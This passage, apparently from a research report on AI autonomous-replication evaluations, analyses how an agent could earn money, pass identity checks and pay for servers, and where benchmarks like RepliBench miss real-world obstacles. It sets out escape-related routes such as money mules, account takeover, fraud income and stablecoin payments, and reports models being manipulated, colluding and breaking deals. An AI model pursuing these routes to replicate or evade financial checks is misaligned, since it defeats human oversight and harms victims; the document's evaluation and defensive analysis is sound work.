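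The four-link example shows how hard this condition is to meet. Suppose that defenders shut down any agent they detect, and that an agent which has made one copy immediately starts on another. If it completes the sequence with probability c each time, it makes c/(1 − c) copies on average before it is shut down, so c has to exceed 50% for the average to exceed one. If the detection chance per failure, d, is 0.01 and the agent keeps its progress within each sequence, it makes about 1.5 copies on average and the population tends to grow. With d at 0.1, it makes about 0.03 and the population dies out. The average is one copy when d is about 0.014. Even at an average of 1.5 copies per agent, a population founded by a single agent would die out about two times in three, because defenders would often catch the founder or its first few copies. The example also overstates the agent's chances, since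 it ignores unpaid bills, crashed servers and everything else that could end a copy without a failed attempt.

Cooperation between agents can raise the chance of success. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's invented cases, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time and needs a 20% success rate to grow. Each doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2%, but any group of more than about 463 agents would grow. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16.

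Few replication tests impose any losses. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes an exception, a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down the services an agent has deployed. This builds a loss rate into the test, although the process reclaims resources and doesn't search for the agent.

### What failure on one task rules out

AISI treats failed tasks as evidence that a model likely can't replicate, rather than multiplying its scores. This argument is sound if replication requires the missing capability, but a task usually represents only one way of doing what the sequence requires. In a fault tree, some events need all of several conditions, while others need any one of them. Replication needs all of its conditions, because a model must obtain weights, find a place to run, acquire resources and persist. But there are several ways to get the money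 or computing power that count as resources, and a model that fails at one could still try the others.

For example, every model failed RepliBench's KYC task when AISI published its first results. If passing such a check were indispensable, that alone would reduce the chance of the whole sequence to zero. AISI concluded more narrowly that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human enablers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of a person providing the account, and that the agent gets through each of the other three links with the 88% probability in the top row of the table. The chance of the sequence is then about 14%, even though the agent still scores zero on the KYC task.

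Missed routes have led to underestimates in experiments. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested Google DeepMind's milestone method on ten ordinary multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They multiplied the success rates at the milestones and compared the result with the agent's success rate over 100 complete runs. The estimate was accurate for nine of the ten tasks when a run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order. It was significantly too low for seven when any run that ended with the right answer counted, because the agents were reaching the answer in ways that the milestones did not include. Højmark and colleagues had chosen highly sequential tasks, which favoured the method, and replication surely offers more alternative routes than those tasks did.

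Højmark and colleagues found a worse problem with expert bits, Google DeepMind's other measure. The probabilities calculated from expert bits were far too low and had little relation to actual success rates. The scoring adds at least one bit for every step, even when the expert accepts the model's first suggestion, and each bit halves the estimated probability of success. A model that needed no correction in a hundred steps would therefore get an estimate of 1 in 2^100. Expert bits may still help to compare models, but they do not measure a model's chance of succeeding alone.

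Work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, treats completeness as a separate claim that needs its own support. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument, which claims that a model can't carry out harmful cyberattacks. They propose testing the easiest routes to harm first, reasoning that a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. They accept that nobody can list novel attacks in advance, and propose watching for them after release and revising the case. That remedy is weaker for an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the people who devise the tests to be competitive with users and the AI itself at finding strategies, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable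 Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists unresolved objections to the inability argument in an example safety case, including that two of its claims rest on the same testing method, and finds strong grounds for removing that argument.

To show that a model cannot replicate, evaluators need to find one necessary step at which it fails by every available route. Failures at several steps are not enough if each step still has a route open. For example, a model could fail a KYC check, fail to get its weights past encryption and fail to persuade strangers to send it money, but still replicate if its weights were public and a person paid for the first server.

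## Earning money in simulations and in real markets

An agent that pays for its own servers needs an income, but ARA suites test only a small part of getting one. RepliBench's tasks include persuading simulated people to give them money, and creating a Bitcoin wallet and sending a transaction from it. Models had some success with both in AISI's first results.

Using a wallet is a software task, and it helps only an agent that has money. Persuasion comes closer to earning, but a simulated person has nothing to lose by agreeing and won't demand a refund later. Real customers usually want something for their money. An agent therefore has to find people with work to offer or a reason to buy, compete with sellers who already have good reviews, deliver what it promised, and settle complaints. It also needs an account that can receive payments. After other costs, its income has to cover its computing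 power every month.

### The rent on one server

A common server for large models has eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Cheapest 8xH100 node per hour* (2026), a price comparison from June 2026, lists a lowest rate of $1.93 per chip per hour. At that rate, the server costs about $11,271 for an average month of 730 hours (8 × $1.93 × 730).

Most customers pay more. One-year contracts cost $2.35 per chip per hour in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published on a chip rental company's website, cites a market median of about $3.39. Amazon's prepaid rate is $47.757 an hour for the whole server, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

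If the agent keeps a share m of its sales after paying every cost except server rent, it breaks even when its sales equal the rent divided by m. The last column of the table uses m = 25%.

| Rate | Per chip per hour | Server per month | Server per day | Daily sales needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest listed, from *Cheapest 8xH100 node per hour* | $1.93 | $11,271 | $371 | $1,482 |
| One-year contract, from SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $13,724 | $451 | $1,805 |
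| Market median, from Narahari | $3.39 | $19,798 | $651 | $2,604 |
| Amazon, prepaid, from IntuitionLabs | $5.97 | $34,863 | $1,146 | $4,585 |

An agent that only breaks even can keep its server but can't add another. At the median rate, it would have to clear about $26,400 a month, a third more than its own rent, to save enough every three months to rent a second server for a month. This threshold also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. The price of one-year contracts rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, and SemiAnalysis reports that on-demand capacity had sold out, so even an agent with enough money might have struggled to find a server.

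Some agents would need much less money. A model small enough for a single chip could run for about $1,400 a month at the lowest rate. A large server can also run many agents at once, and if twenty agents shared one at the median rate, each would have to clear only about $33 a day.

Whether agents that can write software could earn enough to pay for the server depends largely on how reliable they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the twenty agents sell small programming jobs for $100 each, that the marketplace keeps 10%, and that clients accept and pay for half of the work. Each job attempted then brings in $45 on average, so the agents need 440 jobs a month to pay for the server. They would also have 220 dissatisfied clients a month, and the bad reviews would soon make new work hard to find. If clients accepted 95% of the jobs, the agents would need only 232 and would have about 12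 dissatisfied clients. RepliBench's pass@10 measure hardly distinguishes these two cases, since an agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@10 of 99.9% but could still fail as a business.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, has built a simulation that covers more of what a business requires. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. Some suppliers try to take advantage of the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

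Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, started with $500 and ended with just over $8,000 on average. The gain of about $7,500 would have paid for the cheapest server in the table for 20 days. In a later test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This balance is slightly less than one month's rent on the cheapest server.

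The simulated business is too small to support a large model, so this result doesn't show that the models couldn't fund themselves. Andon Labs estimates that even a strong human strategy would make only about $63,000 in the year, which would pay for the same server for less than six months. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models with that human estimate, and Opus 4.6 ended with about 13% of it. The models can evidently keep a business solvent for a year, but they miss most of the available profit.

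Andon Labs has also worked with Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a version of Claude called Claudius. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as an agent running the business with no human input. In practice, people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and Claudius had to ask a human before buying anything.

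Anthropic wrote in its report on the first phase of *Project Vend* that it would not hire the AI agent, Claudius, to run a vending business. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. METR was referring to this kind of failure in November 2025 when it contrasted agents' skill at coding with their errors in stocking a vending machine.

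That example was soon out of date. A month later, Anthropic's second-phase report, *Project Vend* (2025), stated that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given Claudius better tools, including a web browser, a record of what it had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was making it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic does not separate the effect of these scaffold changes from that of the newer models. A test that gave an agent only basic tools could therefore understate its ability to earn money.

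Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose some discipline, but that agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. A replicator may therefore gain little financially from having its copies supervise one another.

Claudius coped much better with honest customers than with people trying to exploit it. One employee nearly got both agents to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, and another had to point out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they manipulated the agent into giving away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporters were invited to find weaknesses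 and knew they were dealing with an AI, so an AI selling anonymously might meet fewer such customers. But strangers who discovered that it would give things away would have more reason to exploit it than the reporters did.

### Two shops open to the public

In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to businesses with ordinary customers. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna chose the stock, including candles, books and snacks, and managed the human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders want to find out what the agent can handle, not to make a profit from retail.

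The shop, called Andon Market, has lost money since it opened. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Later reports give different figures for the loss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put it at $62,000 after four months. In September, a reporter from the news site SFGATE found that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, which implies a loss of $40,000. Four months' rent would account for $30,000 of either figure. More importantly for self-proliferation, the SFGATE reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that revenue was far below the cost of the tokens Luna used, so the shop would not have covered the cost of running Luna even with free premises and unpaid staff.

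Andon Labs' café in Stockholm started better. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hired the baristas and managed the inventory. The café took in over $4,000 in its first fourteen days, or about $290 a day, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Mona also made inventive deals, such as one in which a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. But by May less than $5,000 was left of the original budget of over $21,000, mostly because of one-time setup costs, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reports. By November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026). Much of the early revenue probably came from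 customers who were curious about the café.

Both shops lacked customers, whose presence a simulation has to assume. In *When an AI agent opens a new store*, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund says Luna "can do all of those tasks individually", referring to tasks such as buying stock, setting reasonable prices and finding staff. He suspects that turning a profit needs something more strategic. Luna would score well on a suite of separate tasks, but the score wouldn't show what the business lacks.

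These trials were easier than a replicator's situation in that people gave the agents starting capital, premises and a legal way to trade, and nobody was trying to shut them down. But a shop is a poor choice of business for a language model, because it has to pay rent and wages and sells physical goods that the agent can't touch. An agent that sold software or translations would avoid these problems, so the shops' losses are only weak evidence that it would fail. They do show that an agent can be competent at routine business tasks and still earn too little to pay for its own tokens.

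Some of the losses may also come from training that someone could undo. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it too eager to be nice. Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it to bargain harder. Some models may not need this fine-tuning. In the simulated competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

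### Crime as a source of income

A fraudster doesn't need good reviews or satisfied customers, so several of the difficulties above don't apply. Victims reported about $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2024. At the median rate, that would rent about 70,000 eight-chip servers for a year, and a thousandth of it would rent 70. On this view, illicit markets could fund a substantial population of copies even if the agents took a tiny share, and models already have some skill at persuasion.

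The opposing view is that collecting the proceeds is the real limit. Criminals keep less than victims lose, because banks freeze or reverse some payments and accomplices take a share. The models failed RepliBench's KYC task, which supports this view. So does METR's expectation that agents would need to be far more reliable than they were in 2025 to evade fraud teams and law enforcement.

An agent that has difficulty collecting money has to commit more crimes to earn the same amount, and each crime is another chance to get caught. In a made-up example, an agent takes $1,000 from each victim. If it keeps half, it needs about 40 victims a month to rent a server at the median rate. If it keeps only a tenth, it needs 198. If each crime carries an independent 1% chance of getting the agent shut down, its chance of surviving the month is 67% with 40 victims and 14% with 198.

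For a small population of agents, the second view is more convincing. An agent that needs $20,000 a month is hardly affected by the total size of the market, but whether it lasts until the next payment may depend on the share it can keep. The argument is much weaker if a person provides the accounts, whether as an accomplice or as part of ordinary business. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform on which people can hand a company over to agents with access to email, phone, browser and banking. It is still a research preview with a waiting list. If such arrangements become common, some agents will be able to receive and spend money before they do anything wrong, and the business owners will be the first people able to notice if they do.

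## Identity checks and what the simulated ones leave out

An AI agent with paying customers still needs a way to receive their money. Banks check their customers' identities, and an agent has no legal identity. RepliBench's know-your-customer (KYC) task tests whether a model can invent one. AISI infers from models' complete failure at this task that, without human help, they would face "significant barriers" in the traditional financial system.

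### Drawing a person who doesn't exist

The agent has to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a fake identity card that together fool a simple KYC system. Examples published by AISI show that models were far from managing this in early 2025. The models often drew the card with basic graphics code, and the results were too plain to resemble a government document. Sometimes they used an image generator, either alone or with their own edits.

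Some of the failure may have come from poor use of tools, since the better image generators that AISI expected to raise scores would not help an agent that kept drawing identity cards in code. Some models may also have been reluctant to forge a card. AISI saw some models skip parts of tasks that seemed ethically dubious, although it doesn't say whether that happened here.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer result for this task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists passing KYC checks among the skills RepliBench measures but gives no separate score. Tests of image generators suggest that the pictures have improved a lot. In June 2026, the company AI or Not tried 16 image models and got realistic identity documents in 92% of 75 attempts, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*. AI or Not sells software that detects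 AI-made images, so it has an interest in showing that they are a threat. The test averaged fewer than five attempts per model, and the documents only had to look authentic to human reviewers. Abrar, in *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, describes a smaller test by the media research group Dismislab, which does not sell detection software. Two of the four models produced altered identity cards with little resistance, and the other two issued warnings.

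Vinogradov (2026) asked whether such images could get past real verification and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The publicly available generators in the study could imitate the look of an identity document, but not its structure or the details a forensic examiner would check. Both findings can be true, because a card can convince someone who glances at it and still fail a closer inspection. AISI calls its KYC system simple, so a current model using a good image generator could probably pass it, but might not pass a commercial document check.

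Fake IDs good enough to pass some real checks were on sale before the recent image models existed. The US Department of Justice announced that the creator of OnlyFake, a website that sold more than 10,000 digital fake IDs, had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Prosecutors said the IDs let customers get around KYC checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. Biometric Update reports that the site operated from about 2021 to 2024 and that its creator agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. The customers were presumably people, who could deal with any other questions a bank asked, but the case shows that a convincing picture was sometimes enough and that fraudsters could buy one without knowing how to make it.

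### What a bank asks

A thorough provider checks more than the picture. The table lists the stages of a careful online application and shows whether AISI's description of its task includes each one.

| Stage | What the provider wants to know | In AISI's task |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Is the identity document genuine? | Yes, in a simple form |
| Face match | Does the selfie show the person on the document? | Yes |
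| Liveness | Is a living person in front of the camera now? | No |
| Records | Do independent records confirm that the person exists, and is the name on a sanctions list? | No |
| Device and connection | Do the device and location fit the customer's story? | No |
| Manual review | Can the customer explain anything that looks odd? | No |
| Later checks | Does the evidence still hold up when staff look again? | No |

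In AISI's version, the face match adds less than it seems to. Its main purpose is to stop someone from using another person's document. When an agent has invented both the selfie and the card, the provider is comparing two invented pictures. The records stage is a more serious obstacle for the agent, because a bank would find no history for an invented person.

These checks rest on legal duties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its *Horizon Scan* explains that FATF Recommendation 10 calls for financial firms to identify customers from reliable and independent sources, and that Recommendation 22 extends this to some businesses outside finance. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, cites 31 CFR 1020.220, which covers how banks identify and verify new customers, and 31 CFR 1020.210, which requires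 banks to keep customer information up to date, according to risk, and to monitor for suspicious transactions.

The rules let providers decide much of how they check identity. FinCEN describes live audio or video verification as a best practice, and the Department of Justice notes that many institutions let applicants submit scans or photographs of their documents. Some real checks may therefore begin much as AISI's does. A replicator could choose where to apply, so the strictness of the most lenient provider that offers a usable account matters more than that of the average bank.

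The later stages give providers more chances to notice a false customer. FinCEN's warning signs include a connection from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile, and apparent coordination among several similar accounts. FATF adds the use of one device by supposedly different people. A reviewer can also ask for more evidence. In a case FATF describes, a financial institution noticed odd transactions by a company and asked for photographs of the company's premises. The institution's software found that the background in the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the institution had already classed as high risk.

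FinCEN reports that institutions often detect AI-generated documents when they re-examine the documents used to open an account. A test that ends when the checker accepts the application would count such an account as a success. But an agent that rents servers by the month needs the account to last at least until the next payment, and preferably many months longer.

### How often real checks fail

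In its 2025 tests of commercial identity checks, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave seven systems genuine identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fakes supplied with the help of a government forensic laboratory. Only two systems met the minimum standard for rejecting fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The system that rejected the fewest genuine documents turned away 0.6% of them but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fakes. Systems that match selfies to documents did better, with 10 of 16 meeting every minimum standard.

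Liveness detection fell between the two. An active system requires the user to do something, while a passive one only analyses the image. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one of 12 passive systems did. The passive system that met the standard let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

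Providers can make identity checks only so strict before they turn away too many genuine customers. In an earlier DHS round, the median active system recognised real people only 85% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. A bank using such a system would need another way to admit people it wrongly rejected, and would have to secure that route too.

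Several imperfect checks can be strong together. Suppose a provider combined the document system that accepted 13.8% of fakes with an active liveness system from the same round that accepted 3.3% of attacks. If their errors were independent, about one false applicant in 220 would get past both. The chance that an agent eventually gets an account depends on how many times it can try. By the retry formula used earlier for the links of replication, that chance is 31% if one failure in a hundred stops the agent for good, and 0.9% if half do.

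It isn't clear which of these detection rates is closer to the truth. A bank can reject an application without finding the server that sent it, so a single failure may do the agent little harm. But institutions share information about fraud, and repeated applications from one source look suspicious. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, although a system that has detected one kind of fake will probably detect it again.

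The DHS figures measure something slightly different from what an AI agent would attempt. These liveness tests use presentation attacks, in which something such as a printout or a screen is shown to a camera. Fully synthetic video raises other problems, so a low acceptance rate for printouts does not establish a low rate for video. The first evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covered 82 passive algorithms, has the same limitation. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved performance.

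Official alerts show that synthetic identities have passed real identity checks. FinCEN's analysis of banks' reports found that criminals had opened accounts with identities suspected to be AI-made and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of fraud. Banks reported more suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024. FATF describes a fraud in which the perpetrators used deepfakes to authenticate their cryptocurrency wallets. But neither body reports how often such attempts succeed, and banks can only report the cases they notice.

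National fraud statistics don't supply one either. Members of Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, recorded more than 444,000 cases in its database in 2025, the highest total so far, according to *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Professional Security reports that identity fraud fell by 3% that year as criminals moved towards taking over existing accounts, although identity fraud involving bank accounts rose by 10% to over 63,000 cases. The overall fall could mean that the checks deterred criminals, or that more false customers passed unnoticed. Cifas reports growing concern about synthetic identities, but much of the identity fraud it records has a real victim. AISI's task is about inventing a person, and these figures don't count invented identities separately.

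### Ways in without a forged card

A human accomplice can pass every stage in the table honestly, because the document is genuine, the face is live, and the records confirm both. The deception is about who will use the account, and the bank can discover that only from how the account is used later. People who let criminals move money through their accounts are called money mules, and they are common. Cifas members recorded more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*. People under 30 made up 57% of the cases.

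The increase is less dramatic than it looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of it to better detection and to a new filing category that began in 2025. Professional Security counts over 22,000 cases in that category for 2025. If the two counts cover the same cases, there were about 7,700 in the first half of 2025 and more than 14,000 in the second, so the figure for early 2026 was no higher than for the preceding six months. The level matters more than the trend here, because an agent would need only one account and thousands of people a year already lend theirs to strangers or criminal contacts.

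RepliBench doesn't directly test whether an agent could recruit a money mule, since its persuasion tasks involve asking for money, not for the use of a bank account. The use of an account may be easier to obtain, because a mule expects to gain from the arrangement. FATF sketches a scenario in which AI agents help to recruit and manage hundreds of mules. It says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but doesn't identify this as one of them. Relying on a mule also creates new risks for the agent, because the mule could keep the money, lose interest or go to the police.

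Some people will give an agent access to their financial accounts for ordinary reasons. AISI examined over 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems can use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new interfaces let the system carry out transactions as well as read data. AISI did not verify that the interfaces worked as their publishers claimed. If one does work, the agent can use an account whose owner has already passed the identity check, so the bank would have no false document to find if the agent later began paying for copies of itself.

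A criminal who takes over somebody else's account doesn't need a willing person and doesn't have to pass the opening checks, although the provider may ask for proof of identity again when it sees a new device or an unusual request. The shift towards takeover in the British figures suggests that some criminals find this easier than applying in another person's name. For an AI agent, the relevant ability would be hacking or deception, and a score for making identity cards doesn't measure either.

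When a customer is a company, the provider has to establish what the business does and who ultimately owns it, and the owner must normally be a person who can pass an identity check. But much of the additional evidence consists of documents, which language models produce easily. FATF expects criminals to use AI to create invoices, correspondence and websites for fictitious firms. The institution that compared photographs of business premises caught its fraudulent customer because it looked for signs that were hard to fake consistently, so good paperwork would not have helped the customer.

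An agent may be able to use cryptocurrency instead of a bank for part of the process. A person can create an unhosted wallet without applying to a company that would check their identity. *FATF Publications*, from Singapore's Ministry of Law, highlights FATF's concern about the use of unhosted wallets and stablecoins (digital tokens designed to keep a steady price) in money laundering. But the agent would still need a seller of computing power that accepts payment from such a wallet, and the seller may run its own checks.

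### How much the 2025 failure supports

AISI's inference was reasonable for the models it tested. Its KYC system was easier to fool than the checks at a careful bank, so a model that failed against it had little prospect of opening an account at such a bank under an invented name. The inference is weaker for the financial system as a whole. AISI allowed for human enablers, but an agent could also take over someone's account without that person's help. The failure therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that these models could not easily open new bank accounts under invented identities.

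Even that conclusion is now out of date. It depended partly on image quality, which has improved, and partly on how the agents used their tools, which the evaluators could have addressed through better elicitation. Before relying on the 2025 result for a current model, a developer would need to repeat the test with a good image generator and an agent that can use it.

Passing the simulated checks would not show that an agent could pass real ones, because they cover only two of the seven stages in the table and the document test is probably easier than most commercial ones. The significance of a pass would also depend on the provider. At a firm that asks for little more than a photograph of a document, the agent might already have done most of what it needed to, but a bank that requires live video and consults independent records would still have good chances to stop it.

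Evaluators could get better evidence without opening a real account. The DHS facility already measures how often commercial systems accept professional fakes. If the vendors agreed, researchers could submit an agent's images and video to the same systems under controlled conditions and publish the acceptance rate for each stage. Vendors could use the results to improve their products, and evaluators could compare AI agents' acceptance rates with those of human forgers.

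Such a test would still cover only one application. A growing number of copies could open many accounts, but the similarity between those accounts would be a warning sign. If the copies shared one account, a single later check could cut off payment for all of them.

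## Payment systems and fraud detection facing an AI agent

An agent that has opened or borrowed an account still has to get each payment through. At the median price used earlier, an eight-chip server costs about $651 a day, which the hosting company might accept by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. These payment rails (systems that move money between parties) differ in who can check a payment, how long they have to check it, and whether anyone can reverse it. ARA suites test whether a model can operate a payment system, but they give much less evidence about whether the firms behind the system would let the model keep using it.

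### Paying by card

When the agent enters card details at the hosting company's checkout, the company's payment processor sends a request through the card network to the issuer, the bank that provided the card. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. This step, called authorisation, only reserves the money, which reaches the hosting company's bank at settlement, usually a day or more later.

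The processor and the issuer each estimate how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. If the estimate is high, they can decline the payment or ask the cardholder to confirm it, for example in a banking app. Much of the evidence has traditionally come from the customer's behaviour. *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, by the payments company Stripe, mentions browser settings, mouse movements, battery level and window size. These signals disappear when no human is at the checkout, so Stripe relies more on what it knows about the customer and the card from other businesses.

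Stripe says that fraud rates have been near zero since it launched its service for agent purchases with retailers such as Coach and Ashley Furniture. Stripe sells fraud protection, so it has an interest in reporting low rates, and the buyers were presumably people with purchase histories who had sent an agent shopping. An agent posing as an invented customer would have no such history, though an agent using a real person's card would benefit from the cardholder's history.

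The checks continue after the payment. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that American law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. The issuer therefore reimburses a customer whose card is misused, and it can recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback unless the merchant shows that the cardholder authorised the payment. A hosting company that accepts a stolen card is likely to lose the money, so it has a strong reason to close the account.

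Chargebacks protect cardholders but may come too late to stop an agent from replicating. If the dispute arrives after 30 days, the agent has already used computing power worth about $19,500, which the hosting company can't take back. Chargebacks are a greater problem for an agent that sells services, because a client can reverse a payment that the agent has already spent on renting computing power.

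Merchants have long treated automated behaviour at checkout as suspicious in itself, but that is changing. *The Next AI Frontier* expects merchants to keep using bot detection and fraud scoring to block agents until they can reliably prove that a customer authorised the purchase. Chargebacks911, which handles disputes for merchants, warns that systems trained on human behaviour will raise more false alarms as agents buy more, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. The company sells a remedy, but its reasoning is plausible. Merchants who want agents' business will have to relax some of their rules, and hostile agents will then stand out less. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* already describes trusted and hostile agents as looking alike at checkout.

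### Paying by bank transfer

With a transfer, the payer tells its own bank to send the money, and the bank can compare the instruction with what it knows about the account. Warning signs include an unfamiliar device, a payment out of proportion to the customer's income, and money that leaves almost as soon as it arrives. Software flags unusual activity and staff review the alerts. They can restrict or close the account, or hold the payment while they question the customer.

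Banks also have to report suspicious activity to the authorities. In the United States, they send the reports to FinCEN, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. A report does not by itself freeze the account, which may keep working during an investigation. An agent could lose its account weeks after the payment that aroused suspicion, without learning which payment that was. This differs from a test in which a failed step normally produces an error message.

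Small software firms pay hosting companies every month, so an agent that does the same with an honest income might be hard to pick out. In a hypothetical bank with a million business accounts, ten are run by agents that no one controls. If the bank's software flags half of those ten and 1% of the others, staff will receive five alerts about agents and about 10,000 about ordinary customers. They will have to examine about 2,000 accounts for each agent they find. An agent living on fraud is much easier to detect, because victims complain and their banks can trace the money.

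The position changes when a person has given the agent access to an account. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, American law presumes that a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials authorised its electronic transfers, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Wire transfers and commercial payments generally bind the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith. If such an agent paid for copies of itself, the account's owner would probably bear the loss. The owner could withdraw the agent's access, and banks can restrict or forbid agents' use of their payment credentials.

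### Paying in a stablecoin

An AI agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet without anyone's approval. If it holds USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle, it can send $651 to any seller that accepts USDC. No bank assesses the payment first, and the agent cannot cancel it once it has settled, but the payment remains recorded on a public ledger.

Other firms can still intervene. Circle can freeze the USDC held at a particular address, and the issuers of other large stablecoins can do the same with their tokens. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, brings stablecoin issuers under anti-money-laundering rules and requires them to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, and many check where the coins came from.

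These duties apply to businesses that issue, hold or exchange money for other people, but not in the same way to whoever controls a private wallet. An agent with no human principal (a person on whose behalf it acts) would mostly encounter them when it tried to exchange its coins, or when somebody linked the coins to a crime. If it both earned and spent stablecoins, it might never need an exchange.

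*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) indicates how much investigators could learn from the ledger of payments between programs. The researchers examined x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services, usually in USDC. They could link wallets that shared an unusual source of funds and detect money returning to where it started. But several established signs of manipulation were of little use. Honest agents also work around the clock, and they make identical small payments because many services charge a fixed price. A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund all of them from one treasury, just as a fraudster might.

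The ledger does not show who controls a payment. Investigators might be able to tell that a hundred wallets belong together without learning whether a company, a criminal or no person is behind them. Circle could freeze the tokens without knowing this, but it would need a reason for suspicion.

| Rail | Evidence about the payer | What can happen to a flagged payer | Can the money come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
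| Card | History of the customer and card; device and behaviour at checkout | Declined payment, request for confirmation, later loss of the hosting account | Yes, through a chargeback |
| Bank transfer | Account history, recipient, device, source of the money | Held payment, questions, confidential report, restricted or closed account | Sometimes, if the banks act before it moves on |
| Stablecoin | Public history of the wallet, without a name | Frozen tokens, refusal by an exchange | Not at the sender's request |

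### What a successful test payment shows

Models handled RepliBench's cryptocurrency transactions well in 2025. But AISI's public descriptions of its simulated payment processors mention no risk scoring, reversals or freezes. If a processor accepts every correctly completed payment, the task measures only whether the model can use the interface.

Leaving fraud checks out of a simulation matters less for cryptocurrency than for cards. Creating a real wallet and sending a transaction require no one's approval, so a model that can do both in a sandbox could very probably do them outside it. The test doesn't cover how the agent gets the coins or whether anyone will sell it what it needs. With a card, filling in the form is the easy part, and the outcome depends mainly on checks that the simulation lacks. The same score on both tasks would therefore be good evidence of real-world ability only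 for the wallet.

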